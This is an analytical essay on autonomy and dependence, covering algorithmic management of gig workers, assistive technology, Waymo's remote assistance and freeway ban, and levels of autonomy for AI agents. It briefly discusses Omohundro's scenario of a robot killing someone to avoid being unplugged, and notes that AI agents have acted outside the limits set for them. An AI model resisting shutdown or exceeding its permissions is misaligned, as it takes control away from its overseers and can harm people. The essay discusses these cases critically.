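Uber drivers choose their hours, but the app influences that choice. In 2017 Noam Scheiber reported in The New York Times that when drivers tried to log off, the app told them how close they were to an earnings target. It also offered them the next ride before they had finished the current one. Drivers could ignore both, but Susser and his co-authors still treat Uber's methods as an example of manipulation, because the company used data on each driver's behaviour to keep cars on the road when that suited the company.

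Uber drivers' pay has become harder to predict. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who obtained their records from Uber and shared them with the researchers. In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which ended the fixed link between passengers' fares and drivers' pay. Afterwards, average hourly pay fell from about £22 to £19, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel, and Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. The drivers were volunteers, so they may not be typical, and comparing two periods cannot rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers.

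A foundation that is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries makes similar claims. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its writ, the consultancy Oxera found that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data were earning less per hour because of automated pay and ride allocation, losing €7,508 a year on average. Among British drivers, the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. These estimates are provisional, one side in the lawsuit commissioned them, and no court has ruled on them. If they are right, about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose pay, so the software may be shifting money between drivers as well as from drivers to Uber, and a driver would have trouble telling which group she was in.

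Couriers can fare much worse. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux. After expenses, these workers earned under €4 an hour, roughly a third of the minimum wage. Over half said that at least once in the past year they could not afford to eat properly for a whole day.

Software can penalize workers for using a freedom they formally have. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the food delivery company Deliveroo over a system that gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The couriers were allowed to strike, but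 the system could reduce their access to shifts for doing so without any manager deciding to punish them.

Human Rights Watch also surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The results depend on what workers remember and on who chose to answer, but even a much lower rate of mistakes would worry someone who relies on the app to pay her rent. She can choose her hours, and she may be glad of the work, but she keeps it only as long as the company's software does not flag her. This dependence is close to what Pettit means by domination.

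### The Dutch rulings

Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, Dutch courts and regulators have handled much of the dispute over automated dismissal. The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2021, a court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers who had lost their accounts in this way, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

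A more important judgment followed in April 2023, after Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. Uber argued that these decisions were not solely automated because a "Risk team" in Cracow had investigated each case by hand. The lower court accepted this argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also could not show that the team's role was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the judgment as quoted by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

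The court reached this conclusion about three of the drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that it rejected one driver's request. The court also ordered Uber to give drivers information about how it had reached its decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber had still not complied by October and that the court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

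The ruling protects people when the human role in a decision is only nominal. Metikoš regrets that it does not protect them when a person really decides but relies heavily on a software-generated score. A company could therefore comply by hiring more attentive reviewers, without changing anything about the score.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far. It had investigated the years 2018 to 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has since ended these practices.

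Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. The company told reporters that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*), so the two sides disagree about what happened as well as about the law. The software had flagged some of the drivers for taking needless detours to raise the fare. A detour can look the same in the data whether the driver is cheating or avoiding a blocked street, and asking the driver is often the quickest way to find out.

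### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers an estimated 43 million people who work through apps. If a platform controls someone's work, the law will presume that they are an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Employees have rights to a minimum wage and sick pay that the self-employed lack. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classed as self-employed.

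Simet and Bacciarelli explain that the directive also requires companies to tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and allows only a human to decide to suspend or dismiss them. Companies must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private channel to talk and organise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers gain a right to contest decisions and have a person review the important ones. The directive bans companies from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, which would make it harder to target nudges at drivers who are anxious or worn out.

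These rules mostly limit the company's power over workers without restricting their choice of hours. The directive does not require shifts, so a company that imposed them would be making its own decision. Still, drivers who value flexibility have reason to worry, because some companies say they would have to impose shifts if drivers became employees. The rules do less about pay, since a company may still let software set the price of each ride as long as it explains the system and answers for its decisions.

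Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, out of 27, did so, and that unions fear some of the others will use the occasion to weaken existing protections. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) adds that about ten more countries had finished public consultations or published plans. It also reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia complied with parts of the directive. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft.

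The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies. A courier in Berlin generally cannot rely on it against a platform until Germany passes its own law. The GDPR applies directly, so the drivers in Amsterdam could use it.

Many of Berlin's couriers work for a subcontractor rather than the platform, so a courier may have an employment contract with a small firm while another company's app directs the work. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make delivery platforms employ their couriers directly.

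### Assistive technology and setting one's own terms

Disabled people have gained some of the clearest freedoms from technology. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Card and colleagues describe a 45-year-old man who could barely speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. Surgeons implanted electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tried to talk, software turned the signals into words on a screen and read them aloud in a voice like the one he had before his illness. Over eight months, the software got 97.5% of words right, and he used it for more than 248 hours of conversation. The study had only one participant.

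Designers of assistive technology have often measured such gains by how much a person can now do without help. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) closely analysed 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives, selected from 605 published in leading venues. They found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean independence, meaning doing things alone.

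Jang and colleagues think this is a mistake for two reasons. First, nobody is independent in this sense. A woman who goes out "on her own" in a powered wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and people who maintain the chair. Second, disabled people do not always want to do things alone. Some wheelchair users in research that Jang and colleagues cite found a device more trouble than it was worth and preferred to have a carer do the task. A designer who counts that as a failure is putting their own idea of a good life ahead of the user's.

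Jang and colleagues propose that designers ask of disabled people "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" On this view, disabled people's ability to choose when to act alone and when to act with others, and on what terms, matters most. Jang and colleagues call this "relational sovereignty". Dependence then means living on terms that someone else has imposed, and it can happen to a person alone with a machine as easily as to one with a carer. For example, a man who has to use a talking kiosk because the clinic has dismissed its receptionist is dependent in this sense, because he did not choose to do without help.

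Someone might object that independence deserves more credit than this. Help from other people depends on their timetables and moods, and a person who has waited an hour for someone to take her to the toilet may want, above all, not to need anybody. Jang and colleagues can accept this, since they acknowledge that relying on assistants can leave people vulnerable, and a person who sets her own terms may choose to do as much as possible alone. But the objection does show that the right to decide is worth little without decent alternatives. If a person's only carer is unreliable and her only device is clumsy, asking which she prefers doesn't make her much freer.

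A device can give someone an important new ability and also make them dependent on its maker. Second Sight's retinal implants gave more than 350 blind people around the world a rough form of artificial vision. Strickland and Harris (2022) report in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* that the company ran into financial trouble and abandoned the technology. The implants stayed in people's eyes, but users could no longer count on the company for repairs or upgrades. Those whose equipment failed had to search for spare parts or go without the vision it had given them.

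## Machine autonomy as action within set limits

People with retinal implants discovered how much their new ability depended on the company that made the implants. Machines called autonomous also depend on others. Designers choose what a machine can sense and do, its owners choose where it works, and regulators can order an autonomous vehicle off the road.

Under the working definition, a machine is autonomous if it selects its course of action while running, based on the conditions it encounters and without human intervention. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) reached this definition in *Reframing AI Discourse* through a few simple examples that show why looser definitions fail.

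### The prime-number printer and the share trader

Running without human intervention does not by itself make a machine autonomous. Like a music box, a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no intervention once it starts, but the programmer settled every step when writing the code, and nothing that happens during the run changes the result.

Johnson and Verdicchio contrast this with a program that buys shares in the best company available. The programmer has specified how to compare companies, but the purchase depends on data the program receives while running. If two companies tie, one version of the program messages its owner and buys shares in whichever company the owner picks. Another version breaks the tie itself, by choosing the company that is older or first alphabetically, or by generating a random number. Johnson and Verdicchio count the second version as more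 autonomous because nobody has to step in.

It isn't more intelligent, though. Alphabetical order is a poor way to choose an investment, and the owner might well have chosen better. Autonomy in this sense depends on who or what makes the decision, regardless of how good the decision is.

Sensors and moving parts can further reduce the need for people. The owners of a garden sprinkler on a timer still have to switch it off after heavy rain and turn it on in a heatwave. If the sprinkler measures soil moisture, they don't have to do either. A watering robot with wheels and arms could go round every garden in the area and fetch water for the dry ones. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the less intervention a machine needs and the wider its scope of action, the more autonomous it is.

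These two measures can conflict. The moisture-sensing sprinkler may run all summer without help but waters only one garden, while the robot covers the whole neighbourhood but might need someone's help at every locked gate. The definition doesn't settle which of them is more autonomous, and it is hard to see how any formula could unless it took into account what the owners want the machine to do.

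### Why autonomous machines surprise people

The robot's owners may have no idea which garden it is in. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that such unpredictability reflects people's lack of knowledge. The owners have not been watching the robot, so they don't know what its sensors have picked up. Similarly, someone who knew the share trader's criteria and the state of the market could predict what it would buy.

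Random tie-breaking is harder to predict, but for a similar reason. An ordinary random number generator applies a formula to a reading from the computer's clock. To predict the number, someone would need to know the formula and the exact millisecond the program started, and even the designer rarely knows the start time. Other generators split a beam of light and record each photon's path, which nobody can predict.

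The photon case doesn't fit the argument very well, because there may be no missing fact for anyone to learn. Large neural networks don't fit easily either, for a different reason: an engineer can have a complete copy of the network and its input and still be unable to tell what it will do without running it. But all these examples support the main point, that a machine can surprise its owner without having a will of its own, even if not every surprise comes from a missing fact.

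Johnson and Verdicchio add that unpredictability has limits. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, cannot predict where it will turn next but can be sure that it will not climb the wall, because it lacks the parts to do so. Learning does not remove such limits. Microsoft once released a program that learned from Twitter users and began posting racial slurs, but it did not learn to get into people's bank accounts.

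Johnson and Verdicchio use the same reasoning against a scenario from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, because an unplugged robot can't play chess. They reply that someone would have had to give the robot the sensors, the limbs and the instructions to kill.

This reply works well for a machine that can only move chess pieces, but less well for machines with general-purpose parts. An arm that can pick up a kettle can also pick up a knife. A program that can write and run its own code can do almost anything the computer can, including logging in to a bank if it has the password. Johnson and Verdicchio allow that a machine may acquire its instructions by learning, so their argument does not rule out such actions. Designers of such machines have to limit what the machines are permitted to do as well as what they are able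 to do.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Machines are often allowed to do less than they can, or more than they should. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes this using two everyday senses of "autonomous". Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can take care of itself, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control.

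NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed. A mistake could have ended the mission, so a large team of engineers managed the rovers closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it cannot handle. A machine with little ability to act alone and little freedom to do so burdens its operators. One with plenty of both can still cause trouble if the people working with it cannot tell what it is doing or when it will finish.

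Since nothing has either quality completely, Bradshaw and colleagues consider "autonomous system" a misnomer. Even a very simple device can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. A thermostat runs a house's heating for years without help, but it would fail outdoors in Antarctica. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, but he relies heavily on his team, and the team relies on the rest of the navy.

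This reasoning would also imply that nobody is strong, since nobody can lift everything. "Strong" is still a useful word because people usually know what sort of lifting is meant. The argument therefore does not rule out calling a machine autonomous, but the description is incomplete without the task and conditions, which advertisements for machines often omit.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe human control by where a person stands in relation to the "loop" in which a machine senses, decides and acts:

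- With a human in the loop, a person must act or approve before the system's decision takes effect. The share trader that waits for its owner to break a tie works this way.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone being able to step in, at least in time to matter.

Bradshaw and colleagues explain that NASA needed software of the last kind for distant spacecraft because a radio signal to Earth and back takes too long when something urgent goes wrong. On Earth, someone who watches a program that makes a thousand trades a second is on the loop according to the company's procedures, but is out of the loop for any single trade because it happens too fast for them to step in.

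### Driving levels

The best-known scale of machine autonomy is the one for cars in SAE's driving standard. Its six levels differ mainly in who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over in trouble | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | The person | Not applicable |
| 1 | The person, while the system helps with steering or speed | The person | Set conditions |
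| 2 | The person supervises, while the system handles steering and speed | The person | Set conditions |
| 3 | The system | The person, when the system requests it | Set conditions |
| 4 | The system | The system, usually by stopping somewhere safe | Set conditions |
| 5 | The system | The system | Wherever a human driver could cope |

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, which is the places, roads, weather and speeds for which the manufacturer designed the system. The level does not indicate how large this domain is. A shuttle that drives slowly around a university campus on dry days and a robotaxi that covers half a city at night can both be level 4, even though the shuttle could not operate in the city.

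A single number also doesn't show how the work is divided within one trip, in which the passenger chooses the destination and the software chooses the lane. Bradshaw and colleagues raise this among several objections to levels in general. They add that it isn't always clear which of two arrangements ranks higher, and that a scale of duties handed from person to machine leaves out how well the two work together. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, recommended that the Pentagon stop debating levels.

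That may be too harsh in the case of driving. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale for undersea vehicles, and credits the driving levels with showing how such scales can serve as a basis for regulation. The level is a poor measure of how capable a car is, but it establishes whether the person behind the wheel had to watch the road, which a police officer or an insurer needs to know.

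### What confines a Waymo car

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs level 4 robotaxis in about 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars drive only where it has mapped the streets and opened a service. In Austin, that area covered 140 square miles in January 2026, according to a caption in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Paoletto (2026) explains in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company adds cities in steps, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads. Waymo also restricts the types of road its cars can use. Before November 2026, it allowed them on freeways in only five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

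Some of these limits hold more firmly than others. Waymo can keep its cars out of a district by leaving it off the map, but a traffic law restricts a car only if the car's software recognises when the law applies. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading children with its lights on. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that officials in the state counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a school bus in the first months of the school year, and that the company recalled its vehicles in December 2025.

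Waymo's remote staff help when a car's software cannot interpret a scene with confidence. Ryan McNamara (2026), the company's head of operations, described their role in a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the industry. The software sends a request, and an agent answers a question or suggests a path round an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the suggestion. Staff do not watch particular cars or steer them. McNamara writes that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

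Some of the work is more mundane, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions, speaks to the police and arranges towing. The team can also prompt a car stranded on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though as of February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training. Other companies set different limits. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

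Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. That is roughly one hour of staff time for every 340 miles, far too little for anyone to be secretly driving the cars. But it does not show how often a car needs help or what would happen without it. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. McNamara called the raw number of requests immaterial to judging the software. It is hard to agree, since the share of trips a car could finish without an answer is a large part of what self-sufficiency means.

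Even a few seconds of remote advice can also affect safety. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, and its software prompted an agent in Novi, Michigan, to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

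Markey's office thinks the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software ignores dangerous advice. It does, but it also shows that an agent's mistake can undo a correct decision by the software, which had already stopped the car. The report criticises Waymo for basing half its remote staff in the Philippines, but the agent who made this mistake was in Michigan.

Waymo calls its cars fully autonomous, but Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prefers "highly automated" because of the people behind the scenes. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. By Johnson and Verdicchio's definition, a Waymo car is autonomous when it brakes for a cyclist and less so when it waits for advice about a bus. The loop terms don't fit Waymo's remote staff neatly either.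 They are not on the loop, because they do not watch the cars, and they are in the loop only when the software sends a request and proceeds on their answer.

### Why California closed the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered places where people and equipment were at work (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

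Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Waymo had paused its freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and the company reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The department was worried about a particular situation that the cars kept getting wrong, where a mistake could kill someone on foot.

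A freeway is in some ways an easy place for a machine to drive, because it has no crossings or cyclists and everyone on one side travels in the same direction. A construction closure removes much of that simplicity, sometimes overnight. Waymo can leave a whole freeway off a car's route, but the software has to recognise cones and what they mean to keep the car out of a lane that a crew closed an hour ago. A line of patrol cars holding back traffic is harder still, because the officers are changing the rules of the road as they drive. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports more generally that as the company expands, its cars keep meeting situations for which they have no prepared response.

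*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the department acted through Waymo's permits for driverless testing and for carrying passengers. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The cars continued to work on city streets, and the company could still test them on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The cars remained at driving level 4, but in a smaller domain.

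In Bradshaw's terms, the regulators reduced the cars' self-directedness because they doubted the cars' self-sufficiency in one kind of place. Waymo could object that this is under-reliance, since the cars handle most freeway miles well. But the company had already been given one chance to fix the problem, and the workers in the closed lanes had not agreed to take part in another. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work.

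### Other people's work

Many people make it possible for a robotaxi to drive across town with nobody at the wheel. Road crews paint the lines its cameras detect, and other drivers mostly keep to their lanes and stop at red lights. McNamara's letter lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, depot builders, cleaners, security guards and professional drivers who test the technology.

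Some of this work falls to people Waymo and its rivals do not employ. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home from a party and woke to find firefighters opening the door to check on him. A taxi driver would have turned round and spoken to him. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent rang 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

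Human drivers also depend on painted lines, mechanics and the fire brigade, so dependence alone does not make a robotaxi less autonomous than a person. But if the traffic lights fail or a road closes without warning, a driver can ask somebody what is going on, while a robotaxi depends more heavily on its surroundings being what its designers expected, or on someone in Michigan or the Philippines to make sense of them. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore distinguish the "computational artefact", such as the car and its software, from the "AI system", which also includes the people and institutions that make it useful. They call the habit of seeing only the artefact "sociotechnical blindness".

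### Software agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. People limit what an agent can do through permissions and approvals. Permissions determine which files, accounts and websites it can reach. Approvals require it to get a person's consent before certain steps, such as sending an email or deleting data. A user might let an agent read all her bank statements but require her approval before it pays a bill.

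Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, regardless of its capabilities. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguish five levels by the user's role. In their illustration, the user at each level asks the same model, with the same tools, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy.

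- As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when the user wants it to.
- As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and divides the work with it, perhaps leaving it to read the reports while she analyses the data. She can take over any of its tasks.
- As a consultant, the user gives opinions and directions while the agent leads. She can comment or pause it, but may not be able to take over or edit its work directly.
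- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs consent for something risky that she or the developer specified beforehand.
- As an observer, the user can only monitor what the agent does.

The model is the same throughout, so Feng and colleagues are right that a more capable agent is not necessarily more autonomous. The levels correspond only loosely to the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". An approver is in the loop for the risky steps and out of it for many others. An observer is on the loop if the developer has provided a way to stop the agent, and out of it otherwise.

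Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their account, agency depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with a browser, a code editor and a company's customer records has much more agency, even if it checks with its user at every step. Most people would worry more about the second system if it stopped checking, so a level of autonomy is not much use as a warning without a list of what the agent can access.

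Under their definition, a "user" can be another AI agent. An agent that has to consult another before every step therefore has low autonomy on this scale, even if no person is involved. Johnson and Verdicchio's definition concerns human intervention, so the pair of agents would be highly autonomous under it. A company that wants to reassure its customers should therefore specify whether a person or another agent approves each step.

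The same level number can also mean different things on different scales for agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out several scales, including one whose fifth and highest level requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight or control. No existing agent meets that standard. But a developer could place a simple program at Feng and colleagues' fifth level today by letting its user only watch. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, but these would help only if everyone used the same scale.

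An agent's autonomy depends on its users as well as its developers, because users can often decide how much to supervise it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured this among users of its coding agent. Experienced users were more likely than beginners to let the agent work without approval at each step, but they interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they monitor the agent and step in when needed. That may be a sensible way to supervise a fast agent, as long as they are still paying attention. The finding covers one company's customers, many of them programmers who can check the results, and it measures how much independence people grant an agent rather than how much it can handle.

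Agents have also acted outside the limits that people set for them. As with the robotaxis, some limits are harder to break than others. It is much harder for an agent to spend money if it lacks the password to a payment account than if it has the password but has been told not to use it.

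## Who acts when people and machines act together

When an AI agent books a holiday flight for its user, the booking depends on the user's request, the developer's software, the travel site's rankings and the airline's prices, so it is not obvious who or what booked the flight. The sociologist Rammert (2008) raised a similar puzzle in *Where the action is* by asking who flies the tourists to Tenerife.

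### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

When a plane carries tourists, the pilot is the natural answer to the question of who flies them. He knows where the plane is going, can step in if something goes wrong, and may have to answer for it afterwards. But perhaps the crew and the air traffic controllers fly the tourists together, since past accidents have shown that what a pilot says to his co-pilot or to a controller can determine whether two planes collide.

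That answer leaves out the decision to make the flight. The airline chose the route and departure time, and it needed about 200 paying passengers to make the trip worthwhile. It may therefore have the best claim to be flying the passengers, although nobody at its head office steers the plane.

The plane could not fly without its engines and rudders, but they would work the same way on a flight to Oslo, so they do not explain why this plane reached Tenerife. The autopilot is a stronger candidate because it measures and corrects the plane's height, speed and direction for most of the journey. An automatic landing system also sometimes restricts the pilot from intervening. But the autopilot did not choose the destination, and the booking software filled the seats but does not steer the plane.

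Rammert concludes that the flight is the work of a "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs. This view, that their many contributions make up one action, is called distributed agency.

In *Technik und Handeln*, an earlier German treatment of the same example, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer admit that "the engines fly the plane" is misleading by itself, since engines would never do it alone. They recommend looking at how control is divided during the flight, for instance whether the pilot can break off an automated manoeuvre and whether the software can correct the pilot's mistakes.

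Passengers will still say that the pilot flew them. Rammert compares this with crediting Descartes alone for "I think, therefore I am", although he drew on other thinkers and relied on printers and generations of teachers to spread the sentence. Naming one author is a useful simplification. It also reflects a real difference, because another printer would have printed the same sentence, but another philosopher might not have written it. A list of contributors hides this difference unless it also records what each one did.

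### Three levels of agency

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish three levels of agency, each covering a range. They adapted these levels from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who treated them as aspects of a single concept of action.

| Level | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Causality: making a difference | Causing a brief disturbance | Permanently changing how people do something |
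| Contingency: being able to act otherwise | Choosing among a few preset options | Producing new options |
| Intentionality: behaviour explained or steered in terms of beliefs and goals | Others ascribe a simple disposition | Complex beliefs, goals and commitments steer the behaviour |

Suppose a bank customer wants to withdraw €500. At the level of causality, a clerk and a cash machine are equivalent, because either can count out the notes and hand them over.

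A bank clerk and a cash machine respond differently when a customer changes her mind and asks for a smaller sum in small notes. In 2002 Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer expected the clerk to oblige and the machine to carry on regardless. Six years later, Rammert described cash machines that checked the customer's identity and credit, varied the number of notes, and stopped if they detected misuse. These machines were at the lower end of contingency because their programmers had written all the options in advance. A clerk can also offer an option nobody planned, such as phoning the customer's landlord to ask whether he would accept a transfer.

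At the level of intentionality, the clerk might refuse to pay because he suspects that a fraudster is waiting outside, and he can explain this if asked. People may also say that a cash machine "thinks" a card is stolen, which Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer would count as a weak form of agency at the same level. They rank "BDI agents" higher. These are programs whose code represents beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a program keeps a goal until it achieves it or finds it unachievable, and keeps a commitment until it fulfils it or the other party releases the program from it.

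Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer let a program reach the level of intentionality because of the vocabulary in its code. This may seem odd, but they argue that people also infer one another's intentions from outward signs. They add that societies have often changed whom they count as actors, at one time including gods and more recently giving companies legal personality.

Both points are true, but they are not enough to establish the argument's conclusion. A doctor infers a patient's pain from outward signs, but the patient still feels it. The third level therefore works best as a description of how people and programs use the language of intention, which leaves open whether a program has intentions.

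### How a person can rank below a program

Rammert argues that people often act at a lower level than they could. A clerk who hands over five €100 notes out of habit may be thinking about lunch, while the cash machine next to him is checking a credit limit and deciding whether to pay. Citing the sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann, Rammert estimates that only 5% of what people do involves intentions they have reflected on. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on what counts as one action, but people do often act without reflection, as when they drive home and can't remember the journey.

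The comparison is unfair to the clerk in one respect. Contingency is the ability to act otherwise, and the clerk keeps that ability while he daydreams. He ranks below the machine only if the scale measures what each is doing at that moment. If a customer collapses at the counter, he will stop counting notes and help her. Rammert would expect this, since he says that people start to reflect when something disrupts their routine. The cash machine can respond only to the kinds of disruption its designers provided for. A program can therefore outrank a person at a particular task and moment without being the more capable agent.

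### A brake in five steps

For technical objects, Rammert also offers a finer scale with five steps: passive, semi-active, reactive, proactive and cooperative. He illustrates it with a brake.

A simple mechanical brake is passive because it moves only when someone moves it. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active. If it also measures its own effect and adjusts to the result, it is reactive. The brakes on high-speed trains such as the German ICE and the French TGV are proactive, since they monitor conditions inside and outside the train and can start braking by themselves. When the brakes on different wheels also exchange data and coordinate, they form a cooperative system.

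Rammert thinks the ordinary language of mechanics is enough to describe the lower steps, and in *Technik als verteilte Aktion* (2002) he makes the same point about interaction. It would be silly to say that a bell pull cooperates with a bell, because pulling one just makes the other ring. Football-playing robots that pass the ball back and forth are different, since each can adjust to what the other does.

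The scale ranks devices by how active they are, not by how autonomous they are. Johnson and Verdicchio's *Reframing AI Discourse* defines a machine as more autonomous the less human intervention it needs. A cooperative brake depends on signals from the other wheels, and a driver might have to approve everything it does. In that case, it could rank below a brake that reacts without approval in terms of autonomy.

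### Latour, Suchman, and Johnson and Verdicchio

Bruno Latour rejected such rankings. He defined an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, recounts Latour's example of the automatic door closer, which became common in the late nineteenth century. It was cheaper than paying porters to shut the doors of public buildings, but people now had to time their steps to get through. Brey (2005) describes a "realist" version of this idea, in which artefacts have agency of their own, beyond that of the people who make, regulate or use them.

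Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer agree with Latour that researchers should not assume from the start that only humans act. But they think he makes the opposite assumption by defining an actor as anything that has an effect. This definition does not distinguish a speed bump, which can do only one thing, from a program that selects among several actions.

Latour did distinguish between intermediaries, which pass on what they receive unchanged, and mediators, which alter it. A telephone line is normally an intermediary, while a translator is a mediator. This distinction partly answers the objection, but it doesn't replace the three levels, because Latour thought that even a very simple object could be a mediator.

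The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studies how people draw the line between humans and machines in practice. In the 1980s she filmed people using photocopiers and found that even Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had difficulty. Users worked out what to do as they went along rather than simply carrying out a plan, and they treated each thing the copier did as a response to them. The copier registered only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, so much of what made the exchange resemble a conversation came from the users.

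Suchman's approach would shift attention from the plane to the people who describe the flight. An airline might praise its captain in an advertisement and blame "pilot error" after a crash, although the division of work in the cockpit was the same both times. In 2023 she urged social scientists to challenge talk that makes the agency of AI seem mysterious.

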